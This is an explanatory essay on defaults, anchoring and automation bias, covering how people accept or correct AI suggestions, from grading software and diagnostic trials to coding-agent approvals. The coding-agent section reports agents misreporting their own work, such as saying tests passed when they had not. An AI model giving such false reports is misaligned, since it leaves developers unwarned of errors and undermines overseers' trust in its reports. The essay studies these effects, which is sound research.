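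The default people keep can also be a poor guide to what happens next. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a well-known comparison in which over 90 per cent of people counted as organ donors in countries where they had to opt out, but only a small minority did where they had to opt in. Yet *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (2025) reports that in countries that switched to opting out, the number of deceased donors rose by only 7 per cent on average, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The rule determined whether people who did nothing counted as donors, but it had far less effect on donations.

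### When the first suggestion is good enough

Something similar happens with AI suggestions. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a University of Michigan economics course, where eleven teaching assistants commented on students' essays. For half of the work, they used software built on the language model GPT-4o. The software judged whether the essay met each item in the marking scheme and suggested a comment for each. The teaching assistants could get a different suggestion with one click. They wrote 6,121 comments with the software and asked for a new suggestion only 230 times. In interviews, they said the first suggestion was typically "good enough" and that they preferred to make small edits by hand.

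Teaching assistants accepted a comment when it was good enough, without comparing it with everything else the software could have written. A system that assumes they made that comparison will overestimate how much they liked the comment. To discourage over-reliance, Lu and colleagues left the comment boxes empty, so a suggestion reached the student only if someone inserted it. Even though the software inserted nothing itself, teaching assistants started from an AI suggestion for 51 per cent of their comments.

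The judgements about the marking scheme were committed guesses: the software set each one to "met" or "not met", and it stood unless a teaching assistant changed it. The assistants kept 88.7 per cent. Most of these were probably right, since an expert who marked 60 essays from the course agreed with the same method on 84.6 per cent of items. The two figures come from different people and different sets of essays, and the gap between them is too small to show how many errors the assistants missed. The share of guesses that people keep is weak evidence of a default effect unless one knows how often they would have reached the same answer unaided.

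The software also highlighted the sentences behind each judgement, but the teaching assistants made only 11 corrections to these highlights in 703 essays. They told the researchers that they no longer needed a highlight once they had found the passage, so fixing it seemed pointless. They did correct judgements, because they used them to assign scores. An uncorrected highlight was therefore almost no evidence that they agreed with it, although an uncorrected judgement on the same screen was reasonable evidence of agreement.

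### An assistant's guess and a pre-ticked box

The three channels suggest when people will be more likely to keep an assistant's guess than a pre-ticked box on a form, though this is a prediction, not a measured comparison. A form shows everyone the same box, while an assistant may base its guess on a person's habits, which makes the guess look more like advice meant for them. The assistant may also give a reason, and *Beyond Standard Defaults* (2026), a study of green products, reports that people resist a default less when it comes with a reason. Often the assistant has also already acted on its guess, for example by heating the room or writing the letter, so the person has something to lose by changing it, while a ticked box only describes what will happen later.

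Effort could make people more or less likely to keep an assistant's guess than a default on a form. Unticking a box takes one click, and rewriting a letter takes far longer, but a person can tell a conversational assistant "shorter" or "cooler" and leave the work to it. The number of guesses also matters, because a form asks its questions once, while an assistant may make dozens of guesses in a day, and few people will stop to consider each one.

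Other features should make people less likely to keep the guess. They soon notice that a room is too warm, whereas a poor pension setting may not trouble them for decades. They also see the same guess repeatedly, which gives them more chances to change it. People who are familiar with an assistant's mistakes are less influenced by its recommendations. The Michigan teaching assistants all said they kept in mind that the AI could be wrong, and they knew the subject well enough to judge for themselves first.

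Telling people that a setting is a guess may not help much. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, nudges work about equally well whether or not people know about them, but their effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option. If that holds for an assistant's guesses, people will more readily keep the ones that suit them, so a kept guess is at least weak evidence of what they want.

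## Anchoring and adjustments that stop short

Anchoring is the usual explanation for why a person who wants 18 degrees turns the heating down from 23 and stops at 20. Effort alone doesn't explain it. In the best-known demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the number 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

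### Measuring the pull

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a way to compare anchoring across questions. The *anchoring index* is

(median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor had no influence, and an index of 1 means answers moved as far as the anchors did. For the African countries, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

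The index corresponds to a simple model of correction. Let the *adjustment weight*, k, be the share of the distance from the guess to the person's own preferred value that a correction covers. The final setting is then

guess + k × (own value − guess)

If two groups have the same own value and the same k, their final settings differ by (1 − k) times the difference between the guesses, so the index is 1 − k. The person who wants 18 degrees and turns the heating down from 23 to 20 has covered three of the five degrees, so k is 0.6. If the assistant had set 13 instead, the same k would take them up to 16. The guesses are 10 degrees apart and the results are 4 degrees apart, so the index is 0.4.

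The anchor's pull varies from question to question. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes a study by Jacowitz and Kahneman in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi after comparing it with either 70 or 2,000 miles. The median estimates were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is 0.62 and k is only 0.38.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, searched more than 50,000 anchored estimates for a stable k in each person and found that the available measures of it are not reliable. An assistant therefore can't count on measuring a person's k once and allowing for it afterwards. An index describes how a group answered a particular question, and it poorly predicts what one member of that group will do next.

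### Why people stop early

One explanation is that people stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems acceptable. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, which they know is too high, and move down until a number sounds plausible. Plausible values lie on both sides of the right answer, so people who approach from above tend to stop too high. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) presents two sets of experiments in support of this account.

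Suppose the person who likes 18 degrees finds anything from 16 to 20 acceptable. They will stop at 20 on the way down from 23 and at 16 on the way up from 13, as they would with a k of 0.6. But they will also stop at 20 if the assistant starts at 26, which makes k 0.75, and they will leave a guess of 19 alone, which makes k 0. On this account k depends on the starting guess, and a person who adjusts the setting stops at the edge of what they will accept.

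Epley and Gilovich originally thought that people adjust only from starting points they come up with themselves. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they reported that participants who talked through their reasoning mentioned adjusting from their own starting points but not from numbers the experimenter supplied. If so, people wouldn't adjust from an assistant's guess, because the assistant supplied it. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argued in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010) that people do adjust from supplied numbers, but that uncertainty about which direction to adjust had hidden the effect. When people aren't sure whether the answer is higher or lower, trying harder leads some to adjust up and others down, so the average barely moves. Someone in an overheated room, however, knows that the temperature should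 be lower.

A related idea is that people avoid changes that feel large. In one experiment in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants first considered whether the answer lay within a given distance of the anchor. The researchers openly took this distance from the last digit of each participant's phone number, yet people still adjusted less when it was small. Someone who sees three degrees as a big change on a thermostat may stop at 20 for that reason alone.

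Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), proposed a different mechanism, in which an anchor brings supporting facts to mind. People judging whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles might picture the whole United States from north to south, while for 200 miles they need only picture Louisiana. That picture is still in their minds when they make their own estimate. This can explain why an anchor works even when it is plausible. In an earlier experiment by Northcraft and Neale, prices between $65,900 and $83,900 shifted estimates for a house listed at $74,900, although all of those prices were already acceptable and nobody needed to adjust away from them.

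Strack and Mussweiler tested the idea on 32 students, who judged whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller than 150 metres or than 25 metres, or answered similar questions about its width and about Cologne Cathedral. When the students then estimated the same dimension, the high and low anchors produced answers 1.75 standard deviations apart. When they estimated a different dimension of the same building, the gap was 0.24. If the number alone were responsible, the two gaps should have been about equal.

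Later tests went against this explanation. Harris and colleagues (2019) looked for the supporting facts in five experiments and found no sign of them. Štěpán Bahník, who had co-written a 2016 review with Strack and Mussweiler defending the theory, later asked people to consider an anchor and then name an example from the relevant category. He published the result as *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*.

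A third possibility is that stopping early is sensible. Each further adjustment takes time and improves the answer less than the one before, so eventually another isn't worth making. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* presents a model of this kind that accounts for ten known anchoring phenomena. *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, tests two new predictions, that people should adjust less when time is penalized more heavily and adjust more when errors are. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, based on a timetable and ten past departures. In some rounds they lost points for every second they took, in some for every unit of error, and in others for both or neither. In the second experiment, participants first had to say whether the bus would leave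 before or after a particular time. The table gives the share of the distance to the right answer that participants covered.

| Cost of time | Cost of error | No time shown first | A time shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% | 30% |
| None | High | 58% | 44% |
| High | None | 20% | 25% |
| High | High | 43% | 32% |

Both predictions held up in both experiments, but the percentages are less useful as estimates of k. Lieder and colleagues measured the distance to the actual departure time, which nobody could fully predict, and inferred the starting point from people's answers. Someone who sensibly stays close to the average delay will therefore look like someone who stopped adjusting too soon. The times they showed people were as far apart as two consecutive buses (20 minutes in the paper's example), yet average predictions differed by only about 2 minutes. With a 20-minute gap,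 the anchoring index would be about 0.1 and k about 0.9.

### Time, knowledge and a reason to be accurate

The three explanations predict different things about a person who is correcting an assistant's guess:

| Why people stop early | If they have more time | If they know more | If accuracy matters to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reach an acceptable value | They correct further only if they had been cut short | Fewer values seem acceptable, so they correct further | They look past the first acceptable value |
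| The guess brings supporting facts to mind | Little changes | The guess has no pull if they already know the answer | Little changes, unless they look for facts against the guess |
| More thought isn't worth the time | They correct further if the time costs them little | They need less thought to get close | They correct further |

More time seems to help less than one would expect. In the standard model, people move steadily away from the anchor until they reach a plausible value, so cutting them short should leave them closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 people. In one, participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either twice or half the true length. A time limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds. High hints raised estimates by an average of 1,629 kilometres with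 the limit and 1,507 without it, a difference well within chance. In another study, people who took about 4 seconds per question were no more anchored than people who took about 10. The researchers concluded that the standard model is wrong. They also doubted whether the bus experiments involve anchoring in the usual sense. But none of their own participants earned anything for being accurate, so those with more time had little reason to use it.

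Studies disagree about whether incentives for accuracy reduce anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman found no reduction, while Lieder and colleagues and Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson found one. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the most comprehensive meta-analysis, reports weaker anchoring in studies that offered incentives. But those studies may have differed in other ways, and when *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied incentives and other factors experimentally with 1,968 people, incentives made little or no difference. Having to keep something else in mind did strengthen anchoring, which is a concern for people who correct an assistant while doing other work.

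The evidence that knowledge reduces anchoring is more consistent. In the same experiment, people who felt they knew more about a question were less anchored. In Strack and Mussweiler's extreme case, asking people whether they are over 40 shouldn't change the age they then report. Few professional judgements are that certain. According to Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's chapter *Anchoring effect*, a prosecutor's demand influences the sentences given by judges with more than 15 years of experience.

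Warning people about anchoring is less promising. Epley and Gilovich reported that warnings made people adjust further from their own starting points, but FORRT, which records replications, lists one attempt that found evidence against this and another with mixed results.

### From facts to preferences

Anchoring on factual questions is among the most well-established findings in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations. The effect remained large after correction for publication bias, whereas the average effect of nudges nearly disappeared after a similar correction. A replication project with 36 samples found stronger anchoring than the original studies had.

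A thermostat setting is a different kind of judgement, because no outside fact makes 18 right. It depends on what the person likes, and Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) questioned how well people know this in an experiment that Yoon and colleagues describe in detail. The experimenters showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The purchases were real, and the rules made it best to answer honestly. Students with higher digits offered considerably more.

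Whatever their digits, students also tended to value the products in a sensible order. This consistency could easily mislead an assistant. If someone always wants the bedroom cooler than the living room and the nights cooler than the days, their settings seem to reflect clear preferences, yet the first temperature the assistant chose may have shifted all of them upwards.

Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, which asked how much money people would want to undergo an unpleasant experience, and did not find the effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tried the product experiment with 78 students and found no significant effect on what the students would pay for any of six products. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes their conclusion that anchoring was "very weak" for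 goods and absent for simple lotteries. But Bergman and colleagues (2010) found anchoring for five of six products among 116 Swedish students.

Yoon and colleagues ran new experiments to find out why. The failed product study had used computer-generated numbers instead of social security digits, and a laboratory instead of a classroom, but neither change explained the difference. The anchoring effects in the new experiments were strong and fell near the middle of the earlier range. A meta-analysis of all the product studies confirmed that anchoring changes what people will pay, and found no sign of selective publication. The effect seems to be real, but its size varies for reasons that are still partly unclear.

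One reason has good support from *Anchoring in Payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016), which reports 16 field studies with 21,997 customers who could pay whatever they wanted. The difference in money between two anchors mattered much less than how many customers' usual payments lay between them. By analogy, heating guesses of 18 and 23 degrees would lead to different settings because many people's preferences lie between them, while 35 and 40 would lead to much the same setting. An assistant that guesses well will usually choose values in the range where anchors have an effect. Low anchors also influenced payments more than high ones, so the effect need not be equally strong in both directions.

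### Predicted ratings

The closest parallel to an assistant's guess about taste is a recommender system that displays the rating it expects someone to give. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) studied this on the film site MovieLens in *Is Seeing Believing?*. Users re-rated films, and some users saw a predicted rating, which the researchers had sometimes raised or lowered. The new ratings moved towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. Because the earlier ratings were on record, the researchers could tell that the display had caused the shift. They pointed out that this also affects the system, which learns from these ratings and so partly from its own predictions.

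In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate a television programme straight after watching it, which ruled out poor memory as the reason they deferred to a prediction. Ratings still followed the displayed prediction. In a further experiment with jokes, ratings shifted roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had moved the prediction. A constant k would produce this, although an average over people with different acceptable ranges could look much the same. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were treating the number at least partly as information.

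First-hand experience does not reliably protect people from anchoring. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors influenced people's judgements of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgements of someone else's.

Seeing a predicted rating can change the rating someone gives a programme without changing their opinion of it. Someone who sees a prediction of four stars may enjoy the programme just as much, but form a different idea of what four stars means. This is less likely with a thermostat, because 20 degrees is the same temperature whatever the display showed before.

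### Random numbers and informed guesses

Many anchoring experiments use numbers that people know to be arbitrary, so any influence is clearly a mistake. An assistant's guess, by contrast, may reflect what the person chose last week, and the evidence suggests that this makes it a stronger anchor. Random numbers had less effect in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, as did anchors that said little about the answer in the accompanying experiment. Yoon and colleagues cite a study in which sentences suggested by judges and prosecutors influenced participants more than a lay person's judgement in an unrelated case. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) reports that the evidence for any effect from numbers people merely happen to see has not held up.

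Following an informed guess can be reasonable. Someone who thinks a journey takes 40 minutes and hears 60 from an assistant with traffic data should move most of the way to 60. Guesses about taste deserve less deference because people usually know better what they like, though not always if they have never tried the thing. Either way, the person's correction stops short of what they would have chosen alone, so an assistant that treats the corrected answer as their independent view will misjudge them. The assistant could vary its guesses to estimate how much they shift the person's answers, as Jacowitz and Kahneman did with groups.

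How people make the correction may matter as much as where the guess came from. The large effects mostly come from experiments in which people compare a quantity with a number and then write down an answer. In one of their four studies, Röseler and colleagues had people estimate distances between cities by clicking on a line from 0 to 1,300 kilometres with the hint marked on it. Raising a hint by 100 kilometres lowered estimates by about 56, the reverse of the usual effect. People were also told which side of the hint the answer was on, so they may have clicked near the middle of the remaining range. People might use a thermostat dial the same way. Someone who wants 21 degrees, finds the heating at 23 and turns a dial that begins at 15 to the middle of the cooler range will end up at 19, which is a k of 2. When people had to choose between two options, Röseler and colleagues found no anchoring,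 though with only 60 participants they could have missed a moderate effect.

Anchoring should therefore be strongest when an assistant proposes a plausible number for something the person can't easily judge, such as a budget, a delivery date or a rating. It should be weaker when people can feel the result and change it again, as with room temperature, but none of these experiments had people live with a setting and correct it over several days. The experiments also all used numbers, and a drafted letter can influence its reader in ways that no single number captures.

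## Automation bias and machine errors that reviewers miss

Some tasks have a right answer that researchers know in advance, such as copying a figure from a table or spotting a dangerous command. For these tasks, researchers can plant errors in a machine's output and count how many of them reviewers fail to correct. They can't do this with preferences, because nobody can prove that someone who left the heating at 20 degrees would rather have had 18. In tests with planted errors, reviewers have caught between one in twenty and four in five, depending on the error and on how long they had been reviewing.

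### Missing alarms and wrong advice

People who rely on a machine can make two kinds of error. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, such as overlooking a bad clause in a contract because the AI didn't highlight it. A *commission error* is following the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as accepting a bad clause that the AI wrote.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study that Aviation Today (2000) called the first direct comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka writes in *Automation* that 80 students worked through a simplified flight simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these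 events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group the aid could make mistakes but the other instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of those six on average, while students without it missed 3 per cent. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 65 per cent of these, and only one student followed none.

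The students thought the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when it was right 94 per cent of the time, so too much trust in it doesn't explain these results. The aided group also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the unaided group. But relying on the aid made people worse at handling the events where it failed, which are the ones where corrections would be most useful to a machine that learns from them.

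The 65 per cent figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no wrong advice to follow. Aviation Today describes a study of pilots in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with paper checklists. In another simulation, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, though they said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

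### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger test of how people review an AI's work. They asked 2,784 people in the US, recruited online, to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a figure for a given year and category of emissions, were told that the figure came from an AI, and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had actually written all the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

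Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the experimental group. Beck and colleagues scored only the other seven, of which four were wrong and three were right:

under-correction = wrong suggestions marked as correct / all wrong suggestions

over-correction = right suggestions marked as incorrect / all right suggestions

The first formula counts missed corrections only. Someone who marked a wrong figure as incorrect got credit for catching it, whatever replacement they offered.

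Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect, while the other half only had to mark it. The first group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but also changed fewer correct figures. Its accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the second group, and the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for participants' other characteristics. The effort of finding and typing one number led people to let more errors pass, much as effort leads people to keep a default.

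Overall accuracy can hide this change, because it depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that requiring a replacement makes people miss 5 more of every 100 wrong suggestions but keep 10 more of every 100 right ones. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy rises by about 1.4 percentage points. If the AI were right nine times out of ten, accuracy would rise by 8.5 points. A company that made its assistant harder to correct could therefore see more accurate final results even though users corrected fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

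How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misread digits | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

People could catch a misread digit just by comparing the suggestion with the table. A figure that breaks the rules may match the table and still be wrong, for example because it doesn't cover the whole company. People did worse than chance on these errors, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion was also very hard to judge, because people had to know two ways of accounting for emissions from electricity. Only 21 per cent marked it as correct, so difficult material can also lead people to over-correct.

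Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made alone. Many participants may have misunderstood the rules, in which case the AI didn't mislead them, but they still couldn't correct its mistakes.

Two changes that might have made people more careful had no clear effect. People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than people who saw three right ones. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either, though the bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited them.

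Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors, while sceptics over-corrected more but were more accurate overall. Sceptics had an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. With an assistant that is rarely wrong, their extra over-corrections could outweigh the additional errors they catch.

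People averaged 55 seconds both on the screens they judged correctly and on those they got wrong, so software can't reliably use viewing time to distinguish a considered approval from a missed error. People who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors after adjustment for other differences, but they also over-corrected more.

### Physicians and flawed diagnoses

Online workers checking emissions tables have little expertise to draw on, but doctors can also miss an AI's errors in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The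 researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the physicians.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the suggested next steps. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. That figure includes physicians who never looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

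The trial can't rule out that wrong information from any source, such as a colleague or a textbook, would have lowered the scores just as much. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), both groups had access to ChatGPT's advice, so the trial compares sound AI advice with flawed AI advice, not AI advice with advice from other sources. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same flawed text and telling one that it came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from a human colleague. If the ChatGPT group did worse, the machine's authority would be part of the problem. If both groups did equally badly, the cause would be plausible misinformation in general. A third group with no advice would show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

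*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the baseline. This shows that the wrong advice did harm, but not that it did more harm than a colleague's wrong advice would have.

The choice of remedy depends on why people accept wrong advice from AI. If they defer to it because it is AI, teaching them about its weaknesses should help, whereas if they believe any plausible advice, they need better ways of checking it. A system that learns from their corrections has the same problem in both cases, because it receives the same uncorrected diagnosis.

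Experience only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Even the very experienced group did worse than the emissions checkers did with misread digits, perhaps because a mammogram has no printed answer to check the suggestion against.

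Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating (in traffic-light colours) that averaged estimates from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

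The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light gives physicians a second opinion from other models about where to look, whereas the general accuracy figure is only a reminder to be careful everywhere. If most of the improvement came from the traffic light, the nudge would help only with errors that the other models could detect.

### Approving and interrupting coding agents

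Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's behalf, and has usually asked permission before running a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Approving a plan is therefore much better evidence that the user agreed than approving a command.

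Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To test whether they had, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

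Anthropic published these figures in support of a new "auto mode", in which software reviews each command in place of the user. The software blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic was comparing its own product with review by users. The testers also had no projects of their own to protect, so real users may be more careful. But low stakes alone wouldn't explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they reviewed more requests.

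When an assistant requests permission, nothing happens until the person says yes, so the request is not a committed guess. Auto mode runs commands that pass the software's check without asking, and the user has to step in to stop them. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. This removes many approvals that meant little, but more of the record now consists of users not intervening.

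People often object once they see the results. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, and after about 46 per cent of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. Developers may approve commands without much thought and still complain when the program doesn't work.

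How much code developers keep is a less reliable signal. When the agent wrote nearly all the code in a session, developers kept 65 per cent of what it produced, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. But the code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues note that people may keep more code because it suits them better or because they check it less. The vulnerabilities make the second explanation more likely, although the projects may also have differed.

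Users who approve fewer individual steps aren't always paying less attention. The Decoder, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often when something looks wrong. They seem to move from checking every action to watching for trouble, which only catches errors they can see.

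Agents seldom correct their own errors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 cases of visible disagreement in 20,574 sessions. Some of the sessions came from the same collection as Baumann and colleagues'. Only 9 per cent of the cases had an outcome recorded in the log. In 91 per cent of those, the developer had to object explicitly, and in 3 per cent the agent corrected itself.

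In 23 per cent of the cases, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying a test had passed when it hadn't. Such misreports have grown as a share of all the cases. They can lead to omission errors, because a developer who relies on the agent's report gets no warning that something is wrong. Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that somebody later discovered.

### Errors that look like approval

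Researchers and learning systems both have to decide what it means when a person doesn't object. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, sorts objections into corrections, rejections, interruptions and redirections. If the person accepts the work and moves on, that doesn't count as an objection. But a developer who fails to notice a bug moves on as well. Under a literal reading, several different events become approval:

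| What happened | What the record shows | Literal reading |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed wrong advice | The guess stands | The guess was right |
| The person overlooked a problem the assistant hadn't mentioned | No reaction | There was no problem |
| The person fixed an error by hand without saying so | No objection in the chat | The guess was right, unless the system also checks the final file |
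| The person gave up | The conversation ends | The person got what they needed |
| The person changed a right answer | A correction | The guess was wrong |

Only over-correction, in the last row, looks like disapproval. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI judge to estimate how common the silent cases are in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The judge found a failure in 63 per cent of the conversations, and in 79 per cent of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In most of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never replied to the answer. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in about half of the failures.

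Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The new answers contained far fewer failures, but most of those failures were still silent. The original users never saw the new answers, so this comparison can't show how people react to current models.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that a person's approval can be weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and people approve all the safe commands and 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones, as the testers did. An approved command would then have about a 0.87 per cent chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 1 per cent chance before review. Under the same assumptions, any rejected command would be dangerous.

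Adding reviewers helps only with errors that most people catch. Suppose three people check each emissions figure independently, the majority decides, and each person is as likely to catch an error as the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The majority would catch 91 per cent of misread digits, up from 82 per cent for a single reviewer, but only 23 per cent of rule-breaking figures, down from 31 per cent. With many more reviewers, the majority would catch nearly every misread digit and almost none of the rule-breaking figures, and a system that trusted the majority would rate those figures as increasingly likely to be right.

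## Editing an AI's version of one's own opinion

When an AI drafts a statement of someone's opinion, only that person can say whether it is right, whereas anyone can check an emissions figure against the company's report. This should make errors easier to catch, since nobody needs training to know what they think, but it makes missed corrections harder to count. Researchers therefore also collect what people write, label or answer without the AI's help, and compare it with what they produce with that help.

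### Political paragraphs

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for them, based on the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. The participants had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They then said which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

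Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time. Most of the edits were small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the text before and after, where 1 means identical. Participants strictly preferred the AI paragraph in 63 per cent of the 4,503 cases, preferred their own in 16 per cent, and had no preference in the rest.

Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs, without knowing that AI had written any of them, and rated the texts and their writers on 29 measures. Röttger and colleagues left out the cases where writers preferred their own paragraph and kept every edit, so the comparison covers only texts that the writers might have sent. The AI changed the ratings on all 29 measures. The table shows four of them, along with how acceptable the writers said such a change would be (50 is neutral).

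| How the text or its writer seemed | Change with AI (0–100 scale) | Acceptability to writers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Readers also thought the writers were more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6), less angry, better educated and better paid. The writers generally disliked the idea of AI changing how their opinions, emotions or background came across, but they were happy to seem more confident.

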